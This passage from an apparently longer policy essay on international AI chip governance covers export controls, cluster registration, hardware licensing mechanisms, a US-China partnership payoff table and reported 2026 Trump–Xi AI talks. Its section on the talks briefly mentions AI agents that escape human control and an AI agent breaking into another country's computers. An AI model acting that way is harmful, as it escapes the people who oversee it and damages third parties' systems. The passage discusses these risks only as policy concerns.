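times what it was a year before. Under these assumptions, denial would reduce what the country can do only if it lost more than two-thirds of its chips each year. Progress in methods would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal to reverse the result. This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods, which chip producers cannot enforce at all. Governments would have to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people capable of such research.

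For existing chips, the draft would require members to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s within 120 days and move it to a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Its drafters think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Chip producers could supply sales records, but only the government of the country where a cluster is located can give inspectors access to it.

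Future chips could make these limits easier to enforce. Belfield describes a small additional processor whose electronic certificate would have to be renewed regularly, or the chip would slow down or stop. Producers would then keep some control over chips after selling them, as ASML does over its machines by servicing them. The draft cites an estimate that securing such a mechanism against secret tampering by a government would take two to five years. The drafters hope that adding it to older chips might take another year or two, if inspectors already knew where those chips were.

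Denying chips still helps with verification. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate. By that reasoning, the five states may help a later agreement most by preventing new stocks from building up outside the United States and China.

### China as a partner

O'Keefe expected democracies to form the core of his plan, but conceded that the plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed out. Belfield also thought an agency was more likely to form without China, because Americans feared espionage and China was angry about the export controls. The institute's draft assumes instead that the United States and China would have to lead together.

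If the rival in the example accepts the limits and inspections, the five states can sell it chips for permitted uses and so recover the sales they had given up.

| State | Gain from limits everywhere | Cost if the rival is a target | Net gain | Cost if the rival is a partner | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
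| 4 | 20 | 25 | −5 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 155 | 140 | 15 | 78 | 77 |

Every state now gains, and state 1 could pay 8 a year for enforcement and still gain 2. But the table assumes that state 1 values only safety. If more than 10 of its 60 came from being ahead of the rival, it would refuse, because a partner that can buy chips will not stay as far behind. Gowa makes this point about trade between states that may one day fight. It is probably the biggest obstacle to an agreement, and the draft itself lists giving up the American lead as a drawback.

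Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. They would also fund its regular budget. Other powerful states might join the council later, including some with leverage over AI development, but the chip producers would not be guaranteed seats.

Members would give up much of the control they have over their own trade. They could normally buy AI chips from each other, while non-members would normally be refused, so access to chips is again the reward for joining. Any sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of the whole council. The United States would therefore keep its veto over selling EUV machines to China, and China would gain a veto over selling them to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. The Dutch government has said it will not be dictated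 to by one great power, but it would need both American and Chinese consent to export the machines.

Taiwan is a further difficulty, since China would be unlikely to accept it as a separate member. The drafters note as a precedent that Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

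An agreement with China would also give inspectors access to SMIC and other Chinese factories, which no group of five could secure on its own. The limits would then no longer depend on how far those factories lagged behind. The five would still matter for keeping chips from third countries. The drafters estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

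The council could also cap world output of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, alongside export controls, a register of chips and limits built into the hardware. A cap may be easier on producers than a ban on sales to one country, because scarcity raises the price of everything they still sell. By Olson's rule for firms, a company with nine-tenths of an industry's output loses no revenue from a small cut if each 1 per cent reduction in the industry's output raises the price by about 1.1 per cent. With buyers queuing for chips, a rise of that size is plausible. TSMC might lose little, and the AI companies that buy its chips would bear most of the cost.

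### What each plan needs

| Plan | Who has to act | Type of group | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American domestic law, backed by export controls | United States, with allies helping to keep its lead | Hegemon | Washington has to restrict its own companies |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The producer states | k-group that includes the United States | Members can't withhold chips from the United States |
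| Chips for Peace | United States and its allies | k-group that depends on a hegemon | The same, and China may make its own chips |
| Middle-power coalition | Taiwan or South Korea, with others to share the retaliation | k-group without the United States | American protection and exemptions for defectors |
| Compute pause button | All countries that make or hold many AI chips | Both great powers, in practice | Nobody has yet agreed to start it |
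| The institute's draft agreement | United States and China, then nearly everyone | Both great powers | Each has to want the limit more than the lead |

Belfield writes that his agreement needs only a small group of producers, which is true for withholding chips from everyone else. But the group can supply chips to its own members only if it includes the United States, so the whole plan depends on American consent. The plans that don't give China a leading role also last only as long as Chinese chips lag behind foreign ones. An agreement between the great powers doesn't have that time limit, but it requires two governments to change their minds instead of one.

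### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". According to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing said it respected the American wording.

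People who follow the talks expected little more than warnings. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that several experts did not expect the two sides to discuss a comprehensive system of AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the case of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, and said that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The agreement in the example fails because of the same desire to be ahead.

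A warning channel is also much easier to supply than a limit, because neither government has to trust the other to stop anything. Each benefits from hearing about the other's accidents and loses little by reporting its own, apart from some embarrassment and some secrets.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thought later talks could widen to cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods falls far short of the certified oversight in Belfield's plan, but if both governments came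 to require similar tests, something like it would exist in the two countries that matter most.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. These commitments concern how governments use AI, and none limits the size of the models either country may train.

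The dialogue also did not loosen the chip controls, even though Washington was treating China as a partner on accidents. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad on 16 November, three days before the meeting, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

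The dialogue is bilateral, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no seat in it. Beijing says it wants the United Nations at the centre of any wider system. That would give the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea a voice, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the chips and is not a UN member.
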